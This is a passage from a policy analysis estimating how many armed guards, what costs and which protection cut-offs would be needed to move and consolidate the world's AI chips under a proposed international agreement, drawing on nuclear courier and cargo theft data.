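- Agent-days = convoys × agents per convoy × days per round trip
- Agents needed = agent-days ÷ duty days per agent over the period of the move

A full move in one year makes a good worked example:

| Input | Value | Basis |
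|---|---|---|
| Loads | 26,000 | Central estimate for a full move |
| Trucks per convoy | 3 | Assumption |
| Agents per convoy | 12 | Assumption: three escort vehicles with four agents each |
| Days per round trip | 4 | Assumption: 1,000 miles each way |
| Duty days per agent per year | 150 | OST's travel schedule, less training |

The 12 agents do not include the two drivers per truck, who would be vetted civilians. Of the four days, one is for loading and checking serial numbers, one for the drive, and two for unloading and going home. At 50 miles per hour, a 1,000-mile drive takes 20 hours, within OST's 32-hour limit on continuous travel.

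The number of duty days is based on OST, whose couriers can spend up to three weeks a month on missions or in training, according to the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General in *Alleged Administrative Leave Abuse at the Office of Secure Transportation* (2023). Three five-day weeks a month make 180 days a year, and 30 days of training would leave 150 for missions. The earlier estimate of 100 days for OST left out travel to the starting point, while the four-day trip here includes the journey home.

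With these inputs, 26,000 loads require about 8,700 convoys. Each convoy takes 48 agent-days, so the whole move takes 416,000 agent-days. Doing that work in a year could be managed with 2,800 agents, eight times OST's staff of roughly 350.

The example's 16 soldier-days per trailer is roughly consistent with the German operation of 1990, which took an estimated 200 soldier-days per convoy. Each convoy carried 160 to 320 tonnes of shells, the weight of 10 to 20 trailer-loads of chips, so the guards worked 10 to 20 soldier-days per trailer-load. This is weak support, though, because the German drives were much shorter.

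The 150 duty days may well be too optimistic, judging by OST's record. In 2007 OST had about three agents for every convoy it ran, while the example has one agent for every three convoys. Some of the difference arises because OST's convoys are probably larger, its agents train a great deal, and it has to be ready at short notice, while a chip campaign could book its guards months ahead. But the Star Tribune reported that couriers often worked 75 hours a week, so idle agents can't be the whole explanation.

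### The three scenarios

The hundred-site move uses the same convoys as the full move. But few pickups in the small-cluster move fill a truck, so each uses a convoy of one truck with six agents in two vehicles, which takes 24 agent-days per load.

| Scenario | Loads | Convoys | Agent-days | Agents, one-year move | Agents, three-year move |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full move | 26,000 | 8,700 | 416,000 | 2,800 | 920 |
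| Hundred-site move | 16,000 | 5,300 | 256,000 | 1,700 | 570 |
| Small-cluster move | 3,500 | 3,500 | 84,000 | 560 | 190 |

If small clusters held 100 chips instead of 500, the small-cluster row would rise to 17,500 pickups and 420,000 agent-days, and moving 5% of the world's chips would take as many guards as moving all of them.

The three-year column leaves out new production. If factories kept shipping 15 million chips a year at 15 kg each, they would add about 14,000 loads a year. Guarding those loads would take another 1,500 agents, more than the 920 needed for the existing stock. A long campaign reduces the number of agents needed only if the agreement also cuts production or lets new chips travel with less protection.

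Article V of Scher and colleagues' draft would give each country 120 days to locate, inventory and consolidate its covered clusters, much less time than any of the timelines above. An agent with 150 duty days a year has only 49 in that period, so moving the small clusters would require 1,700 agents. If finding the clusters took the first half of the period, the move would require 3,400.

### What the guards would cost

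The Department of Energy's 2027 request includes about $216,000 per OST employee for pay and benefits. The $300,000 per person per year suggested earlier for a new escort force therefore leaves about $84,000 for travel, vehicles and support. At 150 duty days a year, $300,000 is $2,000 per agent-day.

A new force also has to spend money before its first convoy. An assumed $200,000 per agent would cover about $104,000 in payroll costs during 18 weeks of training, plus a background check, weapons and a share of an escort vehicle.

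The trucks are cheap. The American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI, 2026) found that running an ordinary truck cost carriers $2.336 per mile in 2025, the highest figure its annual survey has recorded. Doubling that to cover a second driver, vetting and satellite tracking gives about $9,300 for a 2,000-mile round trip. With a profit for the carrier, $10,000 per load is a reasonable price for a protected commercial truck.

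For a full move in one year, the guards would cost about $830 million, their training and equipment $555 million, and the trucks $260 million. The total would be $1.6 billion, or $63,000 per load. A three-year move would be cheaper because a third as many people would need training and equipment.

| Scenario | Protected commercial trucks only | Armed convoys, one year | Armed convoys, three years | Armed convoys at OST's average cost |
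|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full move | $260 million | $1.6 billion | $1.3 billion | $22 billion |
| Hundred-site move | $160 million | $1.0 billion | $0.8 billion | $13 billion |
| Small-cluster move | $35 million | $0.3 billion | $0.24 billion | $2.9 billion |

The last column uses $2.5 million per three-truck convoy, the middle of the range for OST, or about $830,000 per load. For a full move, the figure in that column is more than ten times the one-year estimate, and the high cost of OST's agents explains only a small part of the gap. With 2,800 agents at OST's running cost of $910,000 each, a full move would cost $2.8 billion including trucks. Most of the remaining difference arises because OST runs so few convoys per agent.

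A government that copied OST would therefore pay far too much to guard computers. The $22 billion is still a useful ceiling, because the job would cost that much if chip guards were no more productive than nuclear couriers.

### Which assumptions matter most

Every input multiplies or divides the result, so the inputs with the widest plausible ranges affect it most. The table shows how the number of agents needed for a full move changes from the baseline of 2,800 when one input changes at a time.

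| Assumption | Range | Agents needed |
|---|---|---|
| Duty days per agent per year | 200 to 29 | 2,100 to 14,000 |
| Time allowed for the move | Three years to 120 days | 920 to 8,400 |
| Trucks per convoy | 6 to 1 | 1,400 to 8,300 |
| Loads | 11,000 to 52,000 | 1,200 to 5,500 |
| Agents per convoy | 6 to 18 | 1,400 to 4,200 |
| Days per round trip | 2 to 6 | 1,400 to 4,200 |

The low figure of 29 duty days and the range for loads are the ones estimated earlier.

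Planners can choose the deadline, convoy size and the number of guards, and can shorten trips by picking nearby sites. They have less control over the number of loads, and the number of duty days depends on how much travel people will tolerate before quitting. A pilot of a few dozen convoys would establish the number of duty days better than any further study of OST's budgets.

The easiest way to reduce the escort workload is to use longer convoys. Six trucks with the same 12 agents would halve it, although a long line of trucks is harder to protect and takes longer to load at a building with two docks. Longer convoys would not help with small clusters, which fit in one truck.

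Changing all the assumptions at once gives a very wide range. A full move in a year would take 160 agents with 16,000 loads, six trucks and six agents per convoy, two-day trips and 200 duty days per agent. It would take 22,000 agents with 41,000 loads, two trucks and 18 agents per convoy, six-day trips and 100 duty days per agent. Neither extreme is likely, but the actual number is likely to differ from 2,800 by a factor of two or three in either direction.

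### Each country would need its own guards

American escorts would not guard Chinese loads, so no single force would handle the world total. The split below assumes that the United States has 70% of the chips, China 15% and other countries 15%.

| | Loads, full move | Agents, full move in one year | Agents, small-cluster move in one year |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18,200 | 1,940 | 390 |
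| China | 3,900 | 420 | 80 |
| All other countries | 3,900 | 420 | 80 |

For a full move, the United States would need five and a half times OST's staff and about $1.15 billion, compared with OST's 2026 budget of $449 million. Spreading the move over three years would reduce the need to about 650 agents, slightly less than twice OST's staff.

China's figure for small clusters is probably too low, because Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* leaves smuggled chips out of its Chinese totals, and many of those chips may be in groups of a few hundred. But China's large state security apparatus could easily assign 420 officers.

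Countries with few chips should not create an escort service. A country with 0.1% of the world's chips would have 26 loads in nine convoys. One team of 12, borrowed from the national police or army, could escort them all in five weeks. Distances in most countries are also shorter than in the United States, which would reduce the work further.

### The rest of the bill

Guards and trucks are only part of the cost of consolidation. Workers also have to remove and reinstall the equipment, the owners lose computing time, and the receiving sites need enough power and cooling to run it.

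**Freight.** At ATRI's average rate, a full move in unprotected trucks would cost about $120 million. Chips might cost a little more than average to haul, but even doubling the cost would hardly matter. Chips need trailers with soft suspension, and ATRI's *An Analysis of the Operational Costs of Trucking* (2026) found that specialised fleets pay more for their trailers than ordinary truckload carriers do.

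**Removal and reinstallation.** There seems to be no published price for moving a used NVL72 rack, so this estimate assumes 100 hours of technician labor to drain, disconnect, crate, reconnect and test each rack, or 10 hours for an eight-chip server. At $100 an hour, that is $139 per chip for the rack and $125 for the server. At $130 per chip, removing and reinstalling the whole stock would cost about $4.6 billion, nearly three times as much as the armed convoys. Broken equipment would add to that.

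**Lost computing time.** The world's AI chips, with their servers and networking, cost more than $900 billion. If they last five years, owners lose about $0.5 billion to depreciation each day the whole stock sits idle. Taking every chip offline for four weeks would therefore cost $14 billion. A cloud company with paying customers would lose more than its share of this depreciation. If the agreement banned the work a cluster used to do, the move itself would cost the owner less, since the chips would have been idle anyway.

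Each day that a load of racks sits idle costs the owner $19,000. In a one-year move, sending a load under armed escort costs $59,000 more than sending it as ordinary freight, so about three days of waiting with the racks unplugged would cost the owner as much as the escort adds. Movers should leave the machines running until a convoy is confirmed.

**Receiving sites.** Epoch AI puts the capital cost of the Anthropic-Amazon data centre at New Carlisle, Indiana, at $35 billion for about 1.1 gigawatts. That probably includes the computing equipment, which a consolidation site would receive by truck. Assuming the building, power and cooling make up a third of the cost, they come to about $11 billion per gigawatt.

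Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* covers chips sold through 2025, which would draw over 10 gigawatts at full power. The roughly 15 million chips sold in 2026 would draw about 15 gigawatts more. A data centre typically needs about twice as much power as its chips, so running the whole stock would take roughly 50 gigawatts.

| Cost in billions of dollars | Full move | Hundred-site move | Small-cluster move |
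|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary freight | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Extra for protected trucks and armed escort, one year | 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Removal and reinstallation | 4.6 | 2.7 | 0.2 |
| Four weeks without computing | 14 | 7.5 | 0.7 |
| New buildings, power and cooling | 550 | 300 | 28 |

In a full move, new sites would cost more than 300 times as much as the guards. For comparison, Epoch AI found that US investment in AI data centres, hardware and networking reached 1.4% of GDP in early 2026, or about $430 billion a year. A full move would mean spending more than that on new sites for equipment that is already housed. This is a good argument against a full move, whatever the escort costs.

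The small-cluster move could avoid most of its $28 billion cost. It needs about 2.5 gigawatts, or 5% of the power that AI chips use, and a ban on large training runs might free that much capacity in existing data centres. Inspectors might also require some chips to stay switched off, and those could be kept in a secure warehouse. Without the building costs, armed escort is about a quarter of the remaining cost, compared with 8% in a full move, so the cost of guards matters most in the scenario closest to an actual proposal.

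Different parties would bear these costs. Owners would bear the cost of lost computing time unless a government compensated them. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States could use its power to take private property for public purposes, which requires it to compensate the owners. A government would probably pay for the guards from the start.

### Why cost per tonne gives the wrong answer

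Per-tonne costs from the chemical weapons removals may be a poor guide to the cost of moving the world's AI systems, which weigh about 420,000 tonnes. The move would cost $34 billion at the $80,000 per tonne estimated for Syria, or $5 billion to $11 billion at the $13,000 to $26,000 per tonne for West Germany.

Neither cost depended much on weight. If Syria had met its February deadline, moving the same cargo on the same ships would have cost about $15,000 per tonne. Road guards accounted for only about 4% of the German cost.

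The escort bill for chips should also be estimated by multiplying trips, guards and days, rather than by applying a rate per tonne. Armed convoys cost about $3,900 per tonne for a full move but $15,000 per tonne for the small-cluster move, because the trucks in the smaller move are emptier and each one still needs its own guards. A per-tonne rate would also raise the estimate if movers used heavier crates, even if the number of trucks stayed the same.

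### Could governments afford to escort everything?

The total bill for escorting the world's AI chips is easily affordable. Buyers probably spent $330 billion to $430 billion on AI chips in 2026. Guarding a full move would cost $1.6 billion, which is about a day and a half of that spending and 0.2% of the cargo's value. At OST's average cost, the bill would be $22 billion, which is about three weeks of spending and 3% of the cargo's value.

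The claim that armed escort is unaffordable is more plausible for individual small loads. An armed pickup in the small-cluster move costs $90,000 on average, which is 0.7% of the value of a $12.5 million cluster of 500 H100s but 15% of the value of three servers worth $600,000. At OST's average cost, escorting those three servers would cost more than they are worth.

### Recruiting, vetting and training

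OST grew by about 26 agents a year from 2003 to 2007. At that pace, the United States would need about 75 years to recruit 1,940 guards.

But OST recruits on a small scale. An OST recruiter told FreightWaves that the office advertises courier jobs three or four times a year, for one or two weeks at a time. The jobs are in a few cities and involve long absences from home, and ClearedCareers' *Nuclear Materials Courier* lists starting pay of about $79,000 to $82,000.

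By contrast, the Department of Homeland Security (2026) told Congress in June that Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) had hired over 10,000 law enforcement officers with money from a law passed in July 2025. In less than a year, ICE had hired more than three times the number of guards needed worldwide for a full move. ICE had struggled before, and GAO's *Law Enforcement Officer Recruitment and Retention* counted 1,082 vacant officer posts there in 2021. So a government that spends enough can hire quickly, at least when the job is a political priority.

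Training adds several months. The basic course for nuclear couriers lasts 18 weeks, according to the Department of Energy, and covers truck driving, firearms, tactics, communications and law. An earlier class took 21 weeks, according to the Los Alamos Daily Post article *Office Of Secure Transportation Graduates Largest Group Of Federal Agents*. The US Justice Department's Office of Justice Programs puts the total at 1,000 hours, which would be about 56 hours a week over 18 weeks.

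Eighteen weeks is 126 days, so a recruit who started the course on the day the draft agreement took effect would graduate six days after its consolidation deadline, even if hiring and a background check took no time.

Chip guards could manage with a shorter course than nuclear couriers because they wouldn't drive the trucks or need to prepare for a radiation accident. According to the Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General in *The Office of Secure Transportation's Agent Qualifications for Work Performance and Missions* (2023), nuclear couriers also need a security clearance and certification under the Human Reliability Program, which continuously monitors their physical and mental fitness. That much medical monitoring seems excessive for people who guard servers.

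Some of these rules have proved flexible. The Secretary of Energy suspended drug and alcohol tests in April 2020 because of the pandemic, and inspectors found no such tests in 44 of the 57 agents' records they sampled. OST still completed all its missions. For chip convoys, cutting back on background checks would be riskier than cutting back on these tests, because a guard who knows the route and the pickup time could sell both to thieves.

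Slow vetting can be expensive even when recruits are plentiful. After the attacks of September 2001, nuclear sites needed more guards, but new hires had to wait for security clearances, so existing officers worked overtime. The Department of Energy's Office of Inspector General found that Pantex, the Texas plant that assembles nuclear weapons, paid $13.3 million for nearly 282,000 extra hours of overtime, equal to a year's work by about 135 full-time officers. At $47 an hour, overtime is affordable, but OST found that too much of it drives people to quit.

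The quickest way to find guards is to borrow people who already have weapons training and clearances. GAO counted between 13,566 and 13,969 FBI special agents from 2020 to 2024. The American share of a one-year small-cluster move is 390 guards, less than 3% of that number, though the FBI had 983 special agent vacancies in 2024 and would be reluctant to lend agents. Military police could also help where the law allows it. Under the 120-day deadline, the American share rises to about 1,200 guards, and borrowing would be the only option.

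For the larger moves, the main constraint is probably data centre construction, not guards. Epoch AI found that the biggest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in just under two years. A government could hire, vet and train a few thousand guards before the first large site is finished. Scher and colleagues also expect that the need for more data centre capacity could delay consolidation. Guards are the tighter limit only if the chips are going to buildings that already have room for them, as they might in the small-cluster move.

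## Which consignments would justify an armed escort

Cargo theft in the United States is probably too rare to justify an armed escort on financial grounds, even for a $37 million trailer of Nvidia racks. An escort adds about $53,000 to the cost of a protected commercial truck, so it would have to prevent the loss of one such trailer in about every 700 trips to pay for itself. Thieves take only about $1 of every $18,000 worth of ordinary truck cargo. The case for guards therefore depends on how much computing capacity could go untracked under an agreement, and it is much stronger for full trailers than for small clusters.

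### Guarding every load or only some

A rule that every truck carrying AI chips must have guards would be simple. Thieves would have no unguarded category of shipment to look for, and officials wouldn't have to trust a sender's description of the cargo. Inspectors could treat any AI chips on the road without an escort as a violation. Escorting every truck in a full move would cost about 0.2% of the chips' value, and a government might reasonably pay that to avoid arguments over which loads deserve protection.

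The reason to guard only some loads is that trained guards will be scarce at first. Moving just the small clusters within the draft agreement's 120-day deadline would take about 1,700. If a government with 400 tried to guard every load, it could make owners wait, send one or two guards with each truck instead of six, or hire people it hasn't properly vetted, but each of these would weaken protection for the most important loads. Those 400 could fully protect about a quarter of the pickups, and the largest quarter would probably hold most of the capacity.

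### The break-even rule

An escort is worth its cost when

(chance of loss without it − chance of loss with it) × harm from a loss > cost of the escort

An armed escort should be compared with the next best protection, which is usually a sealed and tracked truck with two vetted drivers. If an escort cuts the chance of losing a $37 million load from 0.2% to 0.1%, it saves $37,000 on average, which is less than it costs.

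In a one-year move, an escort costs about $53,000 per load when three full trucks share 12 guards, and about $80,000 when a single truck has six. For a $95 million trailer of compute trays, the shared escort would be justified if it cut the risk of loss by 0.06 percentage points. A single truck carrying a cluster of 500 H100s, worth $12.5 million, would justify its own escort only if the guards cut that risk by 0.64 points.

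### Theft rates for a $37 million load

Verisk CargoNet, which collects theft reports for insurers and the freight industry, counted 3,594 incidents in the United States and Canada in 2025. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses surge to estimated $725 million in 2025* (2026) puts the average loss at $273,990. American trucks carried goods worth $13.2 trillion in 2022, according to the Census Bureau (2025). The estimated $725 million in losses is about 0.0055% of that value, or $2,000 for every $37 million of cargo. Some thefts go unreported, but even five times that loss would be far less than the cost of an escort.

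A survey gives a somewhat higher rate. ATRI's *The Fight Against Cargo Theft* (2025) found one theft in 2023 for every 76 trucks, among trucking companies that had at least one theft that year. If we assume each truck carried 100 loads a year, thieves hit one load in 7,600. In many of these thefts, the thieves took only part of the cargo, and the average loss was $29,000.

Both rates are averages across all cargo, including food and furniture, and thieves have been moving towards more expensive goods. Claims Journal's *Verisk* (2026) reports that the number of incidents fell 25% in the first nine months of 2026 while the average value of stolen goods rose 72%. Nineteen thefts in the third quarter involved goods worth $1 million or more, up from nine a year earlier, and many of them were of high-value electronics and data centre materials.

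Those nineteen thefts allow a rough estimate of AI hardware theft. If ten of them involved data centre equipment and every quarter had as many, thieves would take 40 such loads a year. The accelerators sold in 2026 would fill about 10,000 trailers in the United States, and the switches, cables, cooling equipment and other servers for the same data centres might fill another 40,000. The table uses both totals.

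| Basis for the theft rate | Chance per load | Expected loss on $37 million | Thefts an escort must prevent to pay for itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| All truck cargo, by value | 0.0055% | $2,000 | Cannot pay |
| ATRI's survey, 100 loads per truck | 0.013% | $4,900 | Cannot pay |
| 40 thefts in 50,000 data centre loads | 0.08% | $30,000 | Cannot pay |
| 40 thefts in 10,000 accelerator loads | 0.4% | $150,000 | 36% |

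The last row is too pessimistic because it assumes that every theft involved accelerators. The known cases are also smaller than $37 million. *Organized crime is building an AI hardware cargo theft economy* (Rogelberg, 2026) describes the theft near Reno of a truck carrying about $15 million in semiconductors and Apple products, and the theft of more than $7 million in Nvidia chips from a California warehouse. Nvidia's racks filled about 83 trailers a week in mid-2025, or 4,300 a year. If thieves took none of those trailers, the true theft rate is probably below 0.07%, though victims may not have disclosed a theft.

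To be justified, an escort would also have to prevent thefts that cheaper measures would not. One large logistics company in ATRI's report had 201 thefts in 2023, and electronics made up two-thirds of the value stolen. In 68% of the thefts, thieves used deception to get the cargo from a shipper's warehouse. Only three thefts involved violence, and no reported theft involved weapons.

Guards who arrived with the right truck would stop most of these false pickups, but so would careful checks at pickup. A shipper of consumer goods told ATRI that it had begun checking drivers' licences, vehicle numbers and company registrations before releasing a load. Its thefts fell from more than 13 a year to four. Some of the fall may be luck, since this is one company over two years. But if such checks prevented 70% of thefts, the highest rate in the table would drop to 0.12% and the expected loss to $44,000,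 slightly less than the cost of the escort.

A theft may cost more than the value of the cargo. ATRI uses a rule of thumb from a RAND study of stolen computer hardware, which put indirect costs, such as delays and lost sales, at three to six times the value of the goods. With those costs included, at the 0.08% rate, an escort would need to prevent 26% to 45% of thefts to be justified. The multiplier seems too high here, because the owner has already switched the machines off for the move and the loss of a $37 million rack load is unlikely to cause another $111 million in delays.

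### The same load measured in computing capacity

An agreement's members would care more about missing capacity than about an owner's loss. A B300 counts as about 2.5 H100e, so a rack of 72 B300s has about 180 H100e, or 11 times the draft's threshold. An eight-GPU H100 server is below the threshold.

At the efficiency the draft assumes, reaching the prohibited 10^24 FLOP takes about 11,700 H100e-days. A trailer of racks could do that nearly 70 times in a year. Three trailers of compute trays working together could match the largest training runs of 2025 in a year. Several stolen loads held by one party are therefore much worse than the same number scattered among small buyers.

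The last column below is the cost of the escort divided by the capacity it would save on average, assuming a theft rate of 0.08% and an escort that stops every theft.

| Full trailer | Chip value | H100e | Days to reach 10^24 FLOP | Escort cost per H100e saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 compute trays | $95 million | 5,600 | 2 | $12,000 |
| TPU v7 systems | $13 million | 2,600 | 4.5 | $25,000 |
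| GB300 racks | $37 million | 2,200 | 5 | $30,000 |
| H100 servers | $35 million | 1,400 | 8 | $47,000 |
| Trainium2 systems | $8.5 million | 1,400 | 8 | $47,000 |
| H20 servers | $17 million | 210 | 56 | $315,000 |

Ranking consignments by price would put the H20s ahead of the TPUs, while ranking them by capacity would put the H20s last. H100e is a better guide than price to which loads an agreement should protect, although it is imperfect because Epoch AI compares chips by their rated peak speed.

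To justify an armed escort for a trailer of racks, members would have to value each H100e kept out of the wrong hands at $30,000, nearly twice its price of $17,000 in a new B300. That could be reasonable, because an agreement would make unregistered chips harder to buy and probably raise their black-market price. Rogelberg notes that the black-market price of one Nvidia workstation chip in China has already more than doubled in 2026.

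Much less is at stake in the small-cluster move. At a 0.08% theft rate and one H100e per chip, thieves would take about 1,400 H100e in total if the move were unguarded, compared with about 40,000 H100e from an unguarded full move. That 1,400 H100e is less than one trailer of racks, and far less than the 660,000 H100e that Epoch AI estimates smugglers had brought into China by the end of 2025.

These rates reflect thefts for money. A foreign government or a well-funded group that wanted the computing capacity for itself could plan better attacks, and cargo theft records can't show how often it would try. A planner who thinks such attacks are likely should guard more loads than the table suggests.

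### Setting cut-offs by quantity

Nuclear security rules already set protection by quantity. The Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material, a treaty in force since 1987, puts shipments of at least 2 kg of plutonium or 5 kg of highly enriched uranium in Category I. During international transport, escorts must keep these shipments under constant surveillance and stay in close contact with response forces, though the treaty doesn't require them to carry weapons. Smaller amounts fall into Categories II and III, which need only special precautions such as advance arrangements between the sender, the carrier and the receiver.

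American rules also combine different materials in one total. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts a gram of plutonium as 2.5 grams of uranium-235 and applies its strictest protection when the total reaches 5 kg. Measuring chips in H100e likewise combines different models in one total.

Category I starts at 2 kg of plutonium, a quarter of the 8 kg that the International Atomic Energy Agency treats as roughly enough for a bomb. Chips have no equivalent of a critical mass, so any comparable limit is partly arbitrary. One option is to set it at a quarter of the chips needed to perform 10^26 FLOP of training in a year, the scale that MIRI's simulated evader reached. That much training takes about 3,200 H100e, so the limit would be 800. A second cut-off could be 130 H100e, which is enough to reach the prohibited 10^24 FLOP in three months.

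Loads above 800 H100e would get armed guards, those from 130 to 800 would get an inspector or a second vetted driver, and those from 16 to 130 would travel sealed and tracked. The limits would need regular review, because better training methods let developers do more with the same capacity.

The number of loads each cut-off covers depends on the sizes of small clusters, which nobody has measured. The next table assumes that clusters are equally common in each doubling of size, so there are as many between 250 and 500 H100e as between 500 and 1,000. The average cluster is then about 240 H100e, and moving 1.75 million chips, counted as one H100e each, takes about 7,400 pickups.

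| Guard pickups above | Share of pickups | Share of capacity | Guards for a one-year move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100e | 100% | 100% | 1,180 |
| 130 H100e | 49% | 88% | 580 |
| 250 H100e | 34% | 76% | 390 |
| 500 H100e | 17% | 51% | 200 |
| 800 H100e | 5% | 20% | 60 |

With a cut-off of 250 H100e, a third of the guards could protect three-quarters of the capacity, but this result depends heavily on the assumed cluster sizes. If the number of clusters halved with each doubling in size, the same cut-off would cover only 5% of pickups and a third of the capacity.

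A government that chose a full move might as well guard nearly every load rather than set a cut-off, because most full trailers have similar capacity. Of the six kinds in the earlier table, only the H20 trailer carries less than 1,000 H100e. Guarding only the chips sold in 2026 would protect about 60% of the capacity but still require escorts for just over half of the loads.

Gathering small clusters at depots first, as Libya did with its chemicals, would let guards escort about 1,300 full loads in convoys of three. That would take about 140 guards for a year, compared with 560 for 3,500 separate pickups. The depots would also need protection. Claims Journal lists warehouses and distribution centres as the most common places for theft in the third quarter of 2026. BSI, a standards and consulting company, found that warehouses accounted for a third of thefts in Europe, and warehouses and production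 sites for half of those in Asia.

### Starting with the largest sites

The If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing against building superintelligence, publishes a closely related version of the draft treaty with a commentary. As an alternative to the treaty's own rule, the commentary suggests a staged timetable in which countries would declare and centralise data centres with more than 100,000 H100e in the first 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the next 30, and smaller ones later.

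Few trucks would move in those first 40 days, because most data centres of that size would stay where they are. A government could use the time to borrow guards, survey routes and run trial convoys, though 40 days is too short to train many new recruits. A stricter plan would empty large sites too. If it started with the largest, the first guards would escort full trailers, with many loads coming from the same address.

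According to the commentary, one drawback of later deadlines is that they give countries more opportunities to hide chips and set up secret data centres. Separate deadlines for declaring and moving chips would reduce that problem. Every owner could register serial numbers in the first weeks, and trucks could then collect the chips in order of holding size. An owner who planned to cheat could still leave chips off the register, but could no longer use the wait for a truck as an excuse for not declaring them.

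### Protecting loads without guards

The shipper that tightened its pickup checks is also replacing plastic seals with steel bolt seals, which are harder to tamper with. Seals help against someone who removes a few trays during a stop, but not against a thief who drives away with the trailer.

A tracker helps only if it stays with the goods and keeps transmitting. Police found the Reno trailer empty two weeks later in California, 280 miles away. BSI describes a truck in Mexico that officers recovered only by searching for it after its GPS signal disappeared. Chips should travel with trackers inside several crates as well as on the trailer, and the control room should treat a lost signal as an alarm.

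Checking serial numbers at both ends of the trip makes stolen goods harder to sell openly, because buyers spending millions typically want proof of ownership, according to TechRadar's *AI data center supplies hit by cargo thieves*. The checks don't stop a robbery, and black-market buyers are less strict about proof. But they are cheap enough to use on every load, with or without guards.

**Random escorts.** Suppose guards accompany one small load in five and thieves can't tell which. A robbery succeeds four times out of five, so it is worth trying unless thieves would lose more than four times as much by meeting the guards as they would gain from a success. A long prison sentence might deter people from stealing three servers for $300,000, but it is less likely to deter an organised group that expects $20 million from a trailer of racks. The guards would also have to be inconspicuous, because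 thieves who see an escort can wait for the next truck.

Movers could send compute trays on different trucks from their rack's switches and power equipment, since the trays are less useful without them. But this would only slow down a thief, who may be able to buy the missing parts or connect the trays through an ordinary network. The trucks carrying the switches and power equipment would also be worth robbing if they were unguarded. TechSpot reports that in April 2026 thieves allegedly took 34,560 optical transceiver cables and 96 switch modules that were being shipped to Texas.

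Pickup checks and counts at both ends are the best value of these measures because many thieves rely on false papers. Tracking is also sensible for any consignment above the threshold.

### Splitting loads to avoid an escort

An owner could avoid guards by dividing a shipment. A GB300 compute tray has about 10 H100e, so 18 vans could each carry one tray from a rack and stay below a cut-off of 16 H100e.

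The solution is to apply the cut-off to everything leaving one place during the whole campaign, instead of to each vehicle. Article II of *If Anyone Builds It* already defines a covered cluster in much the same way. Before anyone loads a truck, the inspectorate could use that total to decide whether a consignment needs guards.

Honest owners may have good reasons to split a shipment. Sending 72 GPUs in 18 vans is expensive, but a robber who stops one van gets only four. Splitting is harder on inspectors, who have to follow 18 journeys instead of one. The rule should therefore allow splitting if every part gets the protection that the whole consignment would have had.

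### Escorts that mark out targets

Thieves can use an escort car to identify which truck to follow. TechSpot describes two recent loads of data centre equipment going from Silicon Valley to Southern California, each followed by a private escort vehicle. Another car rear-ended one escort and apparently spun the other off course. Both trucks kept going and never arrived. Daring Fireball's *Organized Thieves Are Targeting AI Server Chips With Violent Highway Hijackings* (2026) quotes the original *WIRED* report, which says that millions of dollars in equipment remain missing.

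*WIRED* could not verify the attacks because its main source withheld identifying details, though others in the freight industry had heard of them. That source and two other security specialists suspect the truck drivers were involved. If so, vetting the drivers would have helped more than a second escort car. In ATRI's survey, 23% of the trucking companies with thefts knew of or suspected an inside job.

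Cargo would be much harder to steal from an armed convoy of several vehicles. The attention a convoy draws is acceptable if its guards reduce the share of thefts that succeed by a larger factor than they increase the number of attempts. For example, if attempts double but the share that succeed falls from 80% to 10%, losses fall by three-quarters.

Travelling unnoticed is a weak alternative to an armed escort. Verisk's *Cargo theft losses more than double to $304 million in Q2* (2026) found that computer equipment worth several million dollars often travels as conventional dry freight, and that thieves use hacked email accounts to find valuable shipments. A plain trailer doesn't hide the cargo from thieves who have read the shipping papers. Limiting who knows the pickup time would help protect both guarded and unguarded loads.

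### Guards who work for the suspect

If a host government wants to divert the chips, its guards don't reduce the chance of loss, so the break-even rule doesn't justify hiring them at any price. Hiring a foreign inspector is a better use of the money. At $2,000 a day, the same rate as a guard, an inspector on a four-day trip costs $8,000 per convoy, or about $2,700 per load in a convoy of three. For a $37 million load, an inspector is worth the cost if their presence cuts the chance of loss by at least 1 in 14,000. Even if foreign travel and interpreters doubled the cost, an inspector would cost about a tenth as much as the armed escort.

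A government would need to divert about 45 trailers of GB300 racks to collect 100,000 H100e, and inspectors counting loads at both ends of the trip would have a good chance of noticing that many missing. It could more easily explain the loss of one or two trailers as a robbery or an accident. Inspectors should therefore travel with the cargo and have an independent way to report its location, and the agreement should not let a host government refuse either on security grounds.
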